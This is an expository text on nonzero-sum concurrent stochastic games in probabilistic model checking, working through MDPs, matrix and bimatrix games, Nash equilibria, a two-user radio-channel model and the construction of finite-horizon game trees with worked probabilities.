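# Nonzero-Sum Concurrent Stochastic Games in Probabilistic Verification, and the Finite-Horizon Game Tree

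## Background: one-shot games, Markov decision processes and model checking

A concurrent stochastic game models several agents who choose actions at the same time, after which their shared system moves at random to a new state and they choose again. For example, two people sharing a radio channel each decide in every time slot whether to transmit or wait, without knowing what the other will do. If both transmit, the signals interfere and the messages may not get through. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, the game is zero-sum, and the natural quantity to compute is how much a player can guarantee against any opponent. Often, though, each player has its own goal. Both radio users want their messages to arrive, and neither minds if the other succeeds. Such a game is nonzero-sum, and analysts look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player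 can gain by changing only its own. When play stops after a fixed number of steps, all possible courses of play fit into a finite tree, and a computer can find guarantees and equilibria by working backward from the ends of the tree to the root.

Methods for verifying nonzero-sum concurrent stochastic games draw on probabilistic model checking, from computer science, and one-shot games, from game theory. The standard model in probabilistic model checking is the Markov decision process, which has a single decision maker. In a one-shot game, several decision makers each act once.

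### What a model checker takes in and returns

Probabilistic model checking verifies systems that involve chance. The user supplies a model of the system and a property in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about events over time, such as "the message arrives within ten steps". A program called a model checker then computes the answer from the whole model, whereas a simulation would estimate it from sample runs. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), the first model-checking algorithms of this kind date from the 1980s and were mainly intended to show that randomised algorithms are correct, which is hard when several processes run at once. Engineers have since applied the technique to airbags, pacemakers and the Bluetooth protocol, whose models had more than ten billion states.

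Model checking can produce a yes or no, a number, or a strategy. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) use the model checker Storm to obtain all three for a children's board game, Orchard, in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. The players share four fruit trees with four pieces of fruit each and throw a six-sided die. Four faces show which fruit to pick, a fifth lets the player pick any fruit, and the sixth moves a raven one step towards the orchard. The players win if they gather all the fruit before the raven arrives. Their only decision is which fruit to take when the die lets them choose.

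The model of this game has about 22,500 states. Storm computes that the highest probability of winning under any strategy is 0.6314. The property that some strategy wins with probability at least 0.6 therefore holds, but it would fail with a threshold of 0.65. Storm can also output a strategy that attains the maximum, and it can compute expected values. The expected length of the game is between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds, depending on how the players choose. The user sets the numerical tolerance for these figures, which is one in a million by default. When Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1, Storm computed a winning probability of 0.5815.

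Besides checking that a model satisfies a property, an engineer can have the computer construct behaviour that satisfies it. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) calls this design task strategy synthesis.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function. When the decision maker picks an available action a in state s, the transition function gives a probability distribution P(s, a) over the next state. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on everything that has happened so far. Together, the strategy and the transition function determine the probability of events such as reaching a target state. The model can also include rewards that are added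 up during play, and the quantity of interest is then the expected total.

To find the best probability of reaching a target, a model checker solves one equation for each state that is neither a target nor a dead end:

v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a)(s′) · v(s′)

Here v(s) is the best probability of reaching a target from state s, with v = 1 at targets and v = 0 at states that cannot reach one. In words, the value of any other state is the average value of its successors under the best action.

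A reduced version of Orchard illustrates the equation. It has two trees with two pieces of fruit each, a die with four equally likely faces, and a raven two steps away. Suppose one piece of fruit is left and the raven is one step away. Two faces of the die win the game, one loses it, and one shows the empty tree and changes nothing, so v = 1/2 + v/4, which gives v = 2/3. The player has no decision to make in that state, but does have one when three pieces remain, two on one tree and one on the other, the raven is two steps away and the die shows the free-choice face. Taking fruit from the fuller tree leads to a state worth 19/24, about 0.79. Clearing the other tree leads to a state worth 20/27, about 0.74, because throws that show the empty tree are wasted, so the optimal strategy is to take from the fuller tree.

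For an objective of this kind, some optimal strategy depends only on the current state and never randomises. With a limit on the number of rounds, however, the best choice can also depend on how many are left. When two players with opposed interests act at the same time, a player may have to randomise, because the opponent can exploit predictable choices.

### One-shot games

A one-shot game, which textbooks call a normal form game, has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each of them, and a payoff function for each of them. All players choose at once. Their choices make up a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and player i receives the payoff uᵢ(a). With only one decision to make, a strategy is just a probability distribution over the player's own actions. It is a mixed strategy if it spreads the probability over several actions. A strategy profile σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) contains one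 strategy for each player. Since the players randomise independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, and player i's expected payoff is

uᵢ(σ) = Σₐ uᵢ(a) · σ₁(a₁) · … · σₙ(aₙ)

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) treats the one-shot game as a degenerate concurrent stochastic game with one state and one round. Software solves a longer game by solving a one-shot game for each state at each step.

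### Matrix games and the minimax theorem

If there are two players and their payoffs always add up to zero, a single table describes the game, hence the name matrix game. Each entry is the payoff to player 1, who picks the row. Player 2 picks the column and receives the negative of the entry. For rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the table is:

| | rock | paper | scissors |
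|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If player 1 chooses rock and player 2 foresees this, player 2 plays paper, so rock guarantees player 1 only −1. The same is true of paper and scissors. If player 1 instead mixes, playing each action with probability 1/3, player 1's expected payoff is 0 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by mixing in the same way.

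John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this to every finite matrix game. Each such game has a value v*. Player 1 has a strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least v* whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has a strategy that keeps player 1's expected payoff to at most v* whatever player 1 does. A player using one of these optimal strategies could announce its probabilities in advance and keep the same guarantee, provided the actual draw stayed secret.

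Linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, finds the value. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, give the program in its standard form. Write zᵢⱼ for the entry in row i and column j, and xᵢ for the probability that player 1 puts on row i, where the table has l rows. Then maximise v subject to

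x₁·z₁ⱼ + … + xₗ·zₗⱼ ≥ v for every column j,
xᵢ ≥ 0 for every row i, and x₁ + … + xₗ = 1.

Each of the first constraints covers one action of the opponent. Together they also cover mixed replies, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against single actions. For rock-paper-scissors the constraints are x₂ − x₃ ≥ v, x₃ − x₁ ≥ v and x₁ − x₂ ≥ v. The three left-hand sides add up to zero, so v cannot exceed 0. To reach v = 0, the probabilities must satisfy x₂ ≥ x₃ ≥ x₁ ≥ x₂, so each must be 1/3. The dual program minimises over player 2's probabilities and gives the same value, along with an optimal strategy for player 2.

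The value is only the average payoff a player can guarantee. Against an opponent who always plays rock, a player using the uniform strategy still averages 0, but would earn 1 by playing paper.

### Bimatrix games and Nash equilibrium

When two players' payoffs do not sum to zero, each player needs a separate payoff table, and the pair of tables is called a bimatrix game. A player can still compute the payoff it could guarantee against the worst possible opponent, but this may be far too pessimistic, since the actual opponent has its own payoffs to consider and may have no reason to do harm. Game theorists therefore ask which strategy profiles are stable.

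A strategy of player i is a best response to the other players' strategies if no alternative gives player i a higher expected payoff against them. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. John Nash proposed the concept in 1950 and proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) recount this history in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*. An equilibrium may require mixed strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. A strategy is a best response if and only if every action it uses with positive probability earns the highest expected payoff available against the others' strategies.

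An equilibrium need not be unique, and the stag hunt is the usual example. Hunters who cooperate can win a large payoff, but a hunter who cooperates alone gets nothing, and those who don't cooperate get a small guaranteed payoff. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a version with three hunters, two of whom form a coalition and act as one player. The coalition can commit neither, one or both of its members to the hunt. In the table, the first number of each pair is player 1's payoff and the second is the coalition's.

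| | neither member cooperates | one cooperates | both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **player 1 holds back** | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **player 1 cooperates** | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

Full cooperation, with payoffs (6, 9), is an equilibrium because player 1 would drop from 6 to 2 by holding back, and the coalition would drop from 9 to 6 or 4 by committing fewer members. The outcome where everyone holds back, with payoffs (2, 4), is also an equilibrium. If the coalition holds back, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by holding back. If player 1 holds back, the coalition gets 4 by holding back and 2 or 0 by committing members.

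There is also a mixed equilibrium. Player 1 holds back with probability 5/9 and cooperates with probability 4/9, while the coalition commits nobody with probability 2/3 and both members with probability 1/3. Against this coalition, player 1 earns 2 by holding back and 6 · 1/3 = 2 by cooperating. Against this player 1, the coalition earns 4 by committing nobody, 9 · 4/9 = 4 by committing both, and only 34/9 (about 3.8) by committing one, so it never commits just one. The expected payoffs are again (2, 4), because the losses from failed attempts to cooperate cancel the gain from the times everyone cooperates, which happens with probability 4/27.

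Nash's definition does not rank (6, 9) above (2, 4), so a tool that reports the payoffs of a single equilibrium needs a rule for choosing one. A common rule is to maximise social welfare, the sum of the players' expected payoffs. In the stag hunt the sums are 6, 6 and 15, so this rule selects full cooperation. The rule is the analyst's and does not explain how players who distrust each other would come to cooperate.

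In a zero-sum matrix game, by contrast, all equilibria give the same payoffs. Player 1 must receive at least the value of the game, since otherwise it would switch to its optimal strategy, and for the same reason player 2 cannot lose more than the value. One linear program is enough to solve a matrix game, whereas Kwiatkowska and colleagues find the best equilibrium of a bimatrix game by first computing the payoffs of all its equilibria.

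### From Shapley to the verification tools

Three years after Nash's theorem, Lloyd Shapley (1953) introduced a model in *Stochastic Games* in which players move from one one-shot game to another, with probabilities that depend on their joint action. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, consider it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley assumed that play ends with probability 1 and proved that two-player zero-sum games of this type have an equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the current state. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped the assumption that play ends. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Fink extended the existence result to many players with their own objectives.

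In Shapley's games, players move simultaneously, but verification researchers worked for years mainly with turn-based games, a subclass in which only one player chooses at each state. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* dates the first studies of this subclass to the 1980s and 1990s. An MDP is the special case in which the same player controls every state with a choice. Turn-based games model simultaneous choice poorly because the second player to move sees the first player's choice. In rock-paper-scissors played in turns, the second player can always win, so the value for the first player falls from 0 to −1.

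Algorithms for concurrent games existed, but no verification software used them until 2018, when Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, implemented the zero-sum analysis and tried it on case studies from security, networks and finance. The same group added Nash equilibria in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2019). Both additions became part of the 2020 release of PRISM-games, which the group describes in *PRISM-games 3.0*. Until then, PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM, had handled only turn-based games with zero-sum objectives.

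## The model: states, simultaneous choices and random transitions

Kwiatkowska and colleagues, whose definition PRISM-games follows, write a concurrent stochastic game (CSG) as a list of eight parts, (N, S, S̄, A, Δ, δ, AP, L):

- N = {1, …, n} is the finite set of players.
- S is the finite set of states, and S̄ is the set of states in which play may start.
- A is the set of joint actions. Each player i has a finite action set Aᵢ, plus an idle action ⊥, so player i's entry in a joint action is either an action from Aᵢ or ⊥.
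- Δ gives the actions available in each state. Player i's available actions in state s form the set Aᵢ(s). If Δ leaves player i with nothing to do in s, then Aᵢ(s) = {⊥}.
- δ is the transition function. For each state s and joint action a, δ(s, a) is a probability distribution over the next state, and δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability of moving to s′.
- AP is a set of atomic propositions, which are basic facts such as "user 1's message has arrived", and the labelling function L lists the ones that hold in each state.

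The idle action gives every joint action n entries, even when some players have nothing to decide. Players idle only when they have no other action, so a modeller who wants to let them pass must add an action such as "wait". Labels let temporal logic formulas refer to facts like "sent" instead of individual states, and have no effect on play.

### Two users and one radio channel

The radio channel from the introduction is a small, complete example. Kwiatkowska and colleagues adapted it from a game without chance, in which simultaneous transmissions always failed. In their version, each of two users has one message and enough energy for one transmission. In every time slot, a user with energy left chooses to transmit (t) or wait (w). If only one user transmits, the message arrives. If both transmit, both messages arrive with probability q, and otherwise both are lost. A transmission uses up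 the user's energy whether or not it succeeds. From here on, q = 1/2.

A state has to record, for each user, whether the message has arrived and whether any energy remains. That makes 16 conceivable combinations, but play can reach only five of them from the start:

| state | user 1 | user 2 | labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **s₀** (start) | not sent, has energy | not sent, has energy | none |
| **s₁** | sent, no energy | not sent, has energy | sent₁ |
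| **s₂** | not sent, has energy | sent, no energy | sent₂ |
| **s₃** | sent, no energy | sent, no energy | sent₁, sent₂ |
| **s₄** | not sent, no energy | not sent, no energy | none |

The transition function has ten rows. User 1's action comes first in each pair.

| state | joint action | next state |
|---|---|---|
| **s₀** | (w, w) | s₀ |
| **s₀** | (t, w) | s₁ |
| **s₀** | (w, t) | s₂ |
| **s₀** | (t, t) | s₃ with probability 1/2, s₄ with probability 1/2 |
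| **s₁** | (⊥, w) | s₁ |
| **s₁** | (⊥, t) | s₃ |
| **s₂** | (w, ⊥) | s₂ |
| **s₂** | (t, ⊥) | s₃ |
| **s₃** | (⊥, ⊥) | s₃ |
| **s₄** | (⊥, ⊥) | s₄ |

The next state is random in only one row, where both users transmit at once. Once play reaches s₃, where both messages have arrived, or s₄, where both are lost for good, it stays there. Play can also stay in s₀ forever if neither user ever transmits.

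Since δ assigns probabilities to whole states, a modeller can correlate the players' outcomes. In this example, after a collision either both messages arrive or neither does. If each message instead arrived independently with probability 1/2, each user's chance would be the same, but the chance that both messages arrive would fall from 1/2 to 1/4. The model would also need two more states, for the cases where only one message arrives and neither user has energy left.

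*Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) reports that the group had already extended the game to three users, with a failure probability that depends on how many of them transmit.

### One step of play

In state s, all players simultaneously pick actions, with each player i choosing from Aᵢ(s). If the joint action is a, the next state is s′ with probability δ(s, a)(s′).

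If player i picks action aᵢ with probability σᵢ(aᵢ), the game moves from s to s′ with probability

Σₐ σ₁(a₁) · … · σₙ(aₙ) · δ(s, a)(s′)

For example, if each user in s₀ tosses a fair coin to decide whether to transmit, each of the four joint actions has probability 1/4. The next state is then s₀, s₁ or s₂ with probability 1/4 each, and s₃ or s₄ with probability 1/8 each.

The product in the formula means that the players randomise independently, as if tossing separate coins. With a shared coin, the two users could avoid every collision by having user 1 transmit on heads and user 2 on tails. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a shared coin can help when there is also an opponent. In its example, two robots have to get an object past a sliding door. At each step, each robot pushes left or right while the opponent chooses which side is open.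 If both robots push towards the open side, they succeed. If both push towards the closed side, nothing happens and they try again. If they push in different directions, the object breaks.

With a shared coin that the opponent cannot see, the robots always push the same way. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 and never breaks the object, so they eventually succeed with probability 1. With separate fair coins, an attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, breaks the object with probability 1/2 and changes nothing with probability 1/4. Their chance v of ever succeeding satisfies v = 1/4 + v/4, which gives v = 1/3. According to Brice and colleagues, no pair of independent strategies guarantees a higher chance.

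PRISM-games treats a coalition as one player, so the guarantee it computes may depend on a shared source of randomness that the real agents do not have.

### Rewards

To measure quantities such as energy or delay, a modeller adds a reward structure r = (r_A, r_S) to the game. The action reward r_A(s, a) accrues when the players choose joint action a in state s, and the state reward r_S(s) accrues for each step that begins in s. Write π for a path, π(i) for its state after i steps, and π[i] for the joint action chosen there. The total reward over k steps is the sum, for i from 0 to k − 1, of

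r_A(π(i), π[i]) + r_S(π(i))

The state reached at the very end adds nothing, because no step begins there.

On one path, user 2 transmits first, user 1 transmits second and both then idle for a step. This path runs from s₀ through s₂ to s₃ and stays there. The reward structure for user 1's delay sets r_S to 1 in the states without the label sent₁ (s₀, s₂ and s₄) and to 0 elsewhere. Over three steps, the path gives user 1 a delay of 2, and the corresponding structure for user 2 gives a delay of 1. A game can carry several reward structures at once, which lets players have separate objectives that are not simply opposed.

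Action rewards suit events such as transmissions. If r_A is the number of users who transmit, the total on the same path is 2. An action reward depends only on the state and the joint action, so it cannot depend on the outcome of the random draw. To reward user 1 for each delivered message, a modeller can set the reward to 1 where user 1 transmits alone and to 1/2 where both transmit. The expected total is the same as if actual deliveries were counted.

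In their 2019 paper, Kwiatkowska and colleagues allowed only rewards of zero or more. Their later definition also allows negative rewards, but adds conditions when play has no step limit.

### Turn-based games and Markov decision processes as special cases

A player has a real choice in a state if they have at least two actions available there. *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) calls a game turn-based if at most one player has a real choice in each state. If the same player has all the real choices, the game is an MDP. If no player has any, it is a Markov chain, which moves by chance alone. Asadi and Chatterjee define MDPs and Markov chains this way in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), by restricting a player's action set to a single action.

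Kwiatkowska and colleagues state the condition for turn-based games slightly differently, requiring that exactly one player in every state has an action other than ⊥. States like s₃ and s₄, where everyone idles, do not strictly meet this requirement, but giving one user a dummy action in each would satisfy it without changing how the game plays out.

In the radio game, only s₀ is truly concurrent. Once play reaches s₁, user 2 makes all remaining decisions, so the rest of the game is an MDP with states s₁ and s₃. Likewise, user 1 makes all remaining decisions from s₂. To make the whole game turn-based, a modeller could let user 1 move first in s₀ and add two intermediate states, one for each choice, in which user 2 replies. But user 2 would then know user 1's choice before replying, which can change what a player can guarantee, as in rock-paper-scissors.

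Fixing the strategies of all players but one also gives an MDP, because the remaining player can treat the others' behaviour as part of the randomness. Suppose user 2 always transmits with probability 1/2 in s₀. If user 1 transmits there, the next state is s₁ with probability 1/2, or s₃ or s₄ with probability 1/4 each. If user 1 waits, the next state is s₀ or s₂, with probability 1/2 each. Finding user 1's best reply therefore means solving an ordinary MDP, and we can use the same reduction to test whether a player could gain by abandoning a proposed equilibrium.

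### What the model takes for granted

The sets of states and actions are finite, and all players act at the same time in each step. Asadi and Chatterjee describe concurrent games as the appropriate model for systems whose components interact synchronously. To model a radio user whose battery drains continuously, or who can start transmitting at any instant, the modeller must first divide energy into units and time into slots.

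The transition probabilities are known exactly. He and Parker call this assumption unrealistic in many settings. Their remedy, discussed later, replaces each probability with an interval.

All players also observe the current state and remember past play. In the radio game, each user therefore observes whether the other has any energy left, which a real device might not be able to do. In both s₀ and s₂, user 1 has energy left and has not sent its message. A device that could monitor only itself could not tell these two states apart, so it could not follow the plan "wait until user 2 has finished, then transmit".

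Games with incomplete information drop this assumption. In *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013), each player has an equivalence relation that groups the states the player cannot tell apart. User 1's relation would group s₀ with s₂ in the example here. Kwiatkowska and colleagues leave strategies under partial observation to future work, so their results apply to players who see everything except one another's current choice.

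### The cost of concurrency

If k players have two actions each, a state in which all of them act has 2ᵏ joint actions, and δ needs a distribution for every one. Two radio users have 4 joint actions in s₀. Ten users would have 1,024, and twenty would have more than a million. In general, the number of rows in the transition table is

Σₛ |A₁(s)| · … · |Aₙ(s)|

This gives 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10 for the radio game. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) measures games without chance by multiplying the same sum by the number of bits needed to name a next state, and notes that the result can be exponential in the number of players. Chance adds more entries because one row can lead to several states. When Kwiatkowska and colleagues gave three radio users up to 25 units of energy each, the model had 150,226 states and 2,115,060 transitions, about 14 per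 state. Three users have at most eight joint actions, but any transmission in this version can fail, so most joint actions have more than one outcome.

*Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (2015) uses a counting argument to show that no encoding can shrink the transition table for every game. In a game without chance, with |S| states and k players who have m actions each, there are |S| · mᵏ combinations of a state and a joint action, and each can lead to any of the |S| states. An encoding that distinguishes all the possible transition functions therefore needs at least |S| · mᵏ · log₂|S| bits for some of them. With 100 states, 20 players and two actions each, that is about 700 million bits.

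Most of these functions are arbitrary tables that no engineer would write down, because real systems tend to have structure. On a radio channel, for instance, the chance of success may depend only on how many users transmit, which takes k numbers to describe instead of 2ᵏ. However, a short description does not by itself make the game easier to solve. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* notes that a more succinct input makes the computational problem harder relative to the input's size. PRISM-games accepts compact descriptions but expands them into explicit matrices before solving the game.

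*Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) restricts the model instead. In its b-bounded games, a playing function P gives the set of players who act in each state, and this set never has more than b members, where b is a fixed constant. The 1-bounded games are the turn-based ones. The transition function takes only the active players' actions as input. If no player is active, the state is uncontrolled and chance alone determines the next state. In the radio game, P(s₀) = {1, 2}, P(s₁) = {2}, P(s₂) = {1}, and P(s₃) and P(s₄) are empty, so the game is 2-bounded.

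If each of k players has two actions, a full table of probabilities for every pair of states and every joint action has up to |S|² · 2ᵏ entries. A b-bounded game, in which at most b players act in any state, needs at most |S|² · 2ᵇ. With 100 states and 20 players, the full table has about 10.5 billion entries, but 40,000 are enough if at most two players act in any state.

Rajasekaran and Vardi introduced the bound on b because complexity theory measures running time against the size of the input, which can otherwise be exponential in the number of players. An algorithm that takes exponential time in such an input takes doubly exponential time in the number of players, so its stated complexity can make it seem much faster than it is.

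The bound suits systems in which many agents take part but only a few interact at any moment. It does not help with a crowded radio channel, where every user has energy at the start and may transmit. With k users, b must therefore be k, and the table is as large as before.

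## From histories and strategies to the finite game tree

The transition table covers a single step. To find the probability that user 1's message arrives within two time slots, an analyst has to follow the game beyond that step, and each user's action in the second slot may depend on what happened in the first.

### Paths and histories

A path π alternates states π(j) and joint actions π[j]. Each move must be possible, so δ(π(j), π[j])(π(j + 1)) > 0 for each step j. A finite path ends in a state, and its length is the number of steps. In the radio game, the path s₀, (w, w), s₀, (t, w), s₁ has length 2. Both users wait, and then user 1 transmits alone. A history is the finite path the players have observed before their next choice.

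Papers differ on whether a history includes the joint actions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues include them, while Rajasekaran and Vardi keep only the states. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance*, distinguish three levels of detail for games without chance. A computation is the sequence of joint actions, a run is the sequence of states, and a trace is the sequence of labels. They call run-based strategies the conventional choice in computer science.

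In the radio game, runs are as informative as full paths, because any two consecutive states determine the joint action between them. Traces are less informative because neither s₀ nor s₄ has a label, so an observer who sees only labels cannot tell an unused channel from one on which a collision has destroyed both messages.

In other games, leaving out the actions changes what players can do. Suppose two players repeat rock-paper-scissors in a model with a single state. A run then shows only how many rounds have been played, so a player whose strategy depends only on the run cannot copy the opponent's last move. Kwiatkowska and colleagues model the repeated game with separate states for a win by either player and for a draw. A run in their model shows the result of each round, but not which actions the players chose.

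### What a strategy may depend on

A strategy σᵢ gives player i a probability distribution σᵢ(h) over the available actions after every history h. In general, a strategy can use everything in h, but many use much less. How much of h a strategy uses determines how much a computer has to store. The examples in this table are all for user 2.

| kind of strategy | what the choice depends on | example |
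|---|---|---|
| memoryless | the current state | while there is energy left, transmit with probability 1/2 in every slot |
| state and time | the current state and the number of steps so far | wait in the first slot, then transmit in the second |
| finite-memory | the current state and the memory of a finite machine | once user 1's message has arrived, let one slot pass, then transmit |
| fully history-dependent | the whole history | once user 1's message has arrived, wait for as many slots as user 1 waited, then transmit |

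The second example is not memoryless because play can be in s₀ in both slots, and the strategy prescribes a different action in each. The third depends on more than the current state and slot number. If play is in s₁ at the start of the third slot, user 2 transmits if user 1 transmitted in the first slot, but waits if user 1 transmitted in the second.

Rajasekaran and Vardi represent finite-memory strategies as probabilistic transducers. A transducer has a finite set of memory states, one of them initial, and two functions. The output function takes the memory state and the current game state and returns a distribution over actions. The update function takes the same two inputs and returns the next memory state. Two memory states, m₀ and m₁, are enough for the third example. The transducer starts in m₀, where it outputs "wait", and stays there while the game is in s₀. When it first reads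 s₁, it still outputs "wait" but moves to m₁. If it reads s₁ again, it outputs "transmit".

No finite machine can implement the fourth example in a game without a step limit, since user 1 may wait for any number of slots and user 2 has to count them. With a limit of k steps, there are finitely many histories, so a machine with one memory state per history can implement any strategy. A state-and-time strategy needs at most k memory states to track the time step. For objectives with a step limit, PRISM-games computes strategies with a separate distribution for each state and time step.

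### Randomising once or at every step

A strategy as defined above is behavioural, meaning that the player draws a new action after each history. The player could instead draw a pure strategy, which never randomises, before play starts and follow it throughout. In games with several steps, this is called a mixed strategy. In a one-shot game, the two kinds of strategy are the same.

By Kuhn's theorem, every strategy of either kind has an equivalent of the other kind if the player has perfect recall, meaning it never forgets its own past observations and actions. For example, suppose user 2 tosses a fair coin in each of two slots to decide whether to transmit, as long as it has energy. It could get the same effect by randomly choosing a plan in advance, with probability 1/2 of transmitting in the first slot, 1/4 of transmitting in the second, and 1/4 of not transmitting at all.

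Main and Randour (2022) show in *Different strokes in randomised strategies* that the equivalence does not hold for finite-memory strategies in games that go on forever. A player who tosses a coin in every round can produce infinitely many sequences of actions, so an equivalent mixed strategy would have to draw from infinitely many pure strategies. A step limit removes this obstacle, because each player then has only finitely many pure strategies.

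The theorem also depends on what histories contain. In single-state rock-paper-scissors, a player might first toss a coin to choose between "always rock" and "always paper". The equivalent behavioural strategy randomises in the first round and then repeats the same action. If histories contain only states, the player cannot tell which action to repeat. Main and Randour therefore assume visible actions, and note that the results change drastically without this assumption.

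### The probability of a path

Once every player has a strategy, each finite path has a definite probability. Consider step j of a path π, and write hⱼ for the history up to that point. Player i picks its part of the joint action, written π[j]ᵢ, with probability σᵢ(hⱼ)(π[j]ᵢ). The players randomise independently, so these probabilities multiply. The game then moves to the next state with probability δ(π(j), π[j])(π(j + 1)). Multiplying over all m steps gives the probability of the path under the profile σ, starting from π(0):

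P(π) = ∏ⱼ [ σ₁(hⱼ)(π[j]₁) · … · σₙ(hⱼ)(π[j]ₙ) · δ(π(j), π[j])(π(j + 1)) ], for j = 0, …, m − 1

The steps need not be independent of one another, because each σᵢ can take the earlier ones into account through hⱼ.

For example, suppose each user transmits with probability 1/3 in the first slot and, if it still has energy, with probability 1/2 in the second. On the path s₀, (w, w), s₀, (t, t), s₃, both users wait, then both transmit and both messages get through. The first step has probability 2/3 · 2/3 · 1 = 4/9. The second has probability 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8, where the last factor is the probability that both messages get through despite the collision, so the path has probability 4/9 · 1/8 = 1/18. A player who can only idle contributes a factor of 1.

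### Objectives with a step limit

An objective assigns a number to each path, and the player cares about its expected value. Three objectives with a horizon of k steps recur in the verification literature:

- Reaching a target set T within k steps is worth 1 if π(j) is in T for some j ≤ k, and 0 otherwise. The expected value is the probability of reaching T in time.
- The reward accumulated over k steps is the total defined earlier for reward structures, which leaves out the state reached at the end.
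- The reward at step k is r_S(π(k)), which depends only on the state where play stands after k steps.

A common variant of the first also restricts which states the path may visit on the way. In one example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot must reach its goal within ten steps without crashing.

Under the profile just described, user 1's message arrives within two steps with probability 5/9. User 1's delay is a reward that counts the steps beginning before its message has arrived, and its expected total over two steps is 31/18, or about 1.72. The expected value of the same reward at step 2 is the probability that the message has still not arrived, which is 1 − 5/9 = 4/9 because a message that has arrived stays delivered. If a target can be left again, having reached it at some point and being there at step k are different objectives.

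Papers differ in how they count steps and in whether they include the final state's reward. Rajasekaran and Vardi's horizon F is the number of states visited, so two steps correspond to F = 3. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022), which studies games whose agents perceive their surroundings through neural networks, adds the final state's reward to the total. Under this rule, the expected delay would be 31/18 + 4/9 = 13/6.

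### Building the tree

All histories up to the horizon fit into one tree. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the game tree for a state s and a number of steps k as the result of playing the game from s for k steps and then stopping. In a proof about games without a step limit, they use deeper and deeper trees to approximate the game.

The game tree follows from the transition table. Its root is the history that consists of s alone. If steps remain at a node whose history ends in state s′, the node has one branch for each joint action available in s′. Each of these branches splits into chance branches, one for each state the joint action can lead to, labelled with the probability of reaching that state. Each chance branch ends at a new node, whose history is one step longer. After k steps the nodes are leaves, and each leaf has one payoff per player, computed from the whole path to it.

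From s₀, the joint actions (w, w), (t, w) and (w, t) each lead to one state, and (t, t) leads to two, so the radio game has five nodes at depth one, in states s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. In the second step, the node in s₀ again has five successors. The nodes in s₁ and s₂ have two each, since the user with energy left can wait or transmit, and the nodes in s₃ and s₄ have one each. The tree therefore has 5 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 11 leaves and 1 + 5 + 11 = 17 nodes. The table lists the leaves, with probabilities under the same profile as before. In each pair of payoffs, user 1's comes first.

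| path to the leaf | probability | message arrived | delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ (w, w) s₀ (w, w) s₀ | 1/9 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| s₀ (w, w) s₀ (t, w) s₁ | 1/9 | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |
| s₀ (w, w) s₀ (w, t) s₂ | 1/9 | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |
| s₀ (w, w) s₀ (t, t) s₃ | 1/18 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| s₀ (w, w) s₀ (t, t) s₄ | 1/18 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| s₀ (t, w) s₁ (⊥, w) s₁ | 1/9 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |
| s₀ (t, w) s₁ (⊥, t) s₃ | 1/9 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
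| s₀ (w, t) s₂ (w, ⊥) s₂ | 1/9 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| s₀ (w, t) s₂ (t, ⊥) s₃ | 1/9 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| s₀ (t, t) s₃ (⊥, ⊥) s₃ | 1/18 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| s₀ (t, t) s₄ (⊥, ⊥) s₄ | 1/18 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The probabilities add up to 1, and weighting each payoff by its probability gives the expected values above. Four of the leaves are in s₃, but each has a different pair of delays, so the final state alone is not enough to score a path.

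### Drawing simultaneous moves one after another

Game theory textbooks usually draw trees in which one player moves at each node. The radio game takes this form if user 1 moves first at the root, as in the turn-based version, and user 2 has one node after each of user 1's choices. User 2's two nodes form an information set, a set of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. A strategy must prescribe the same distribution at every node of an information set, so user 2 cannot react to user 1's choice. The game would therefore be the same if the tree showed user 2 moving first.

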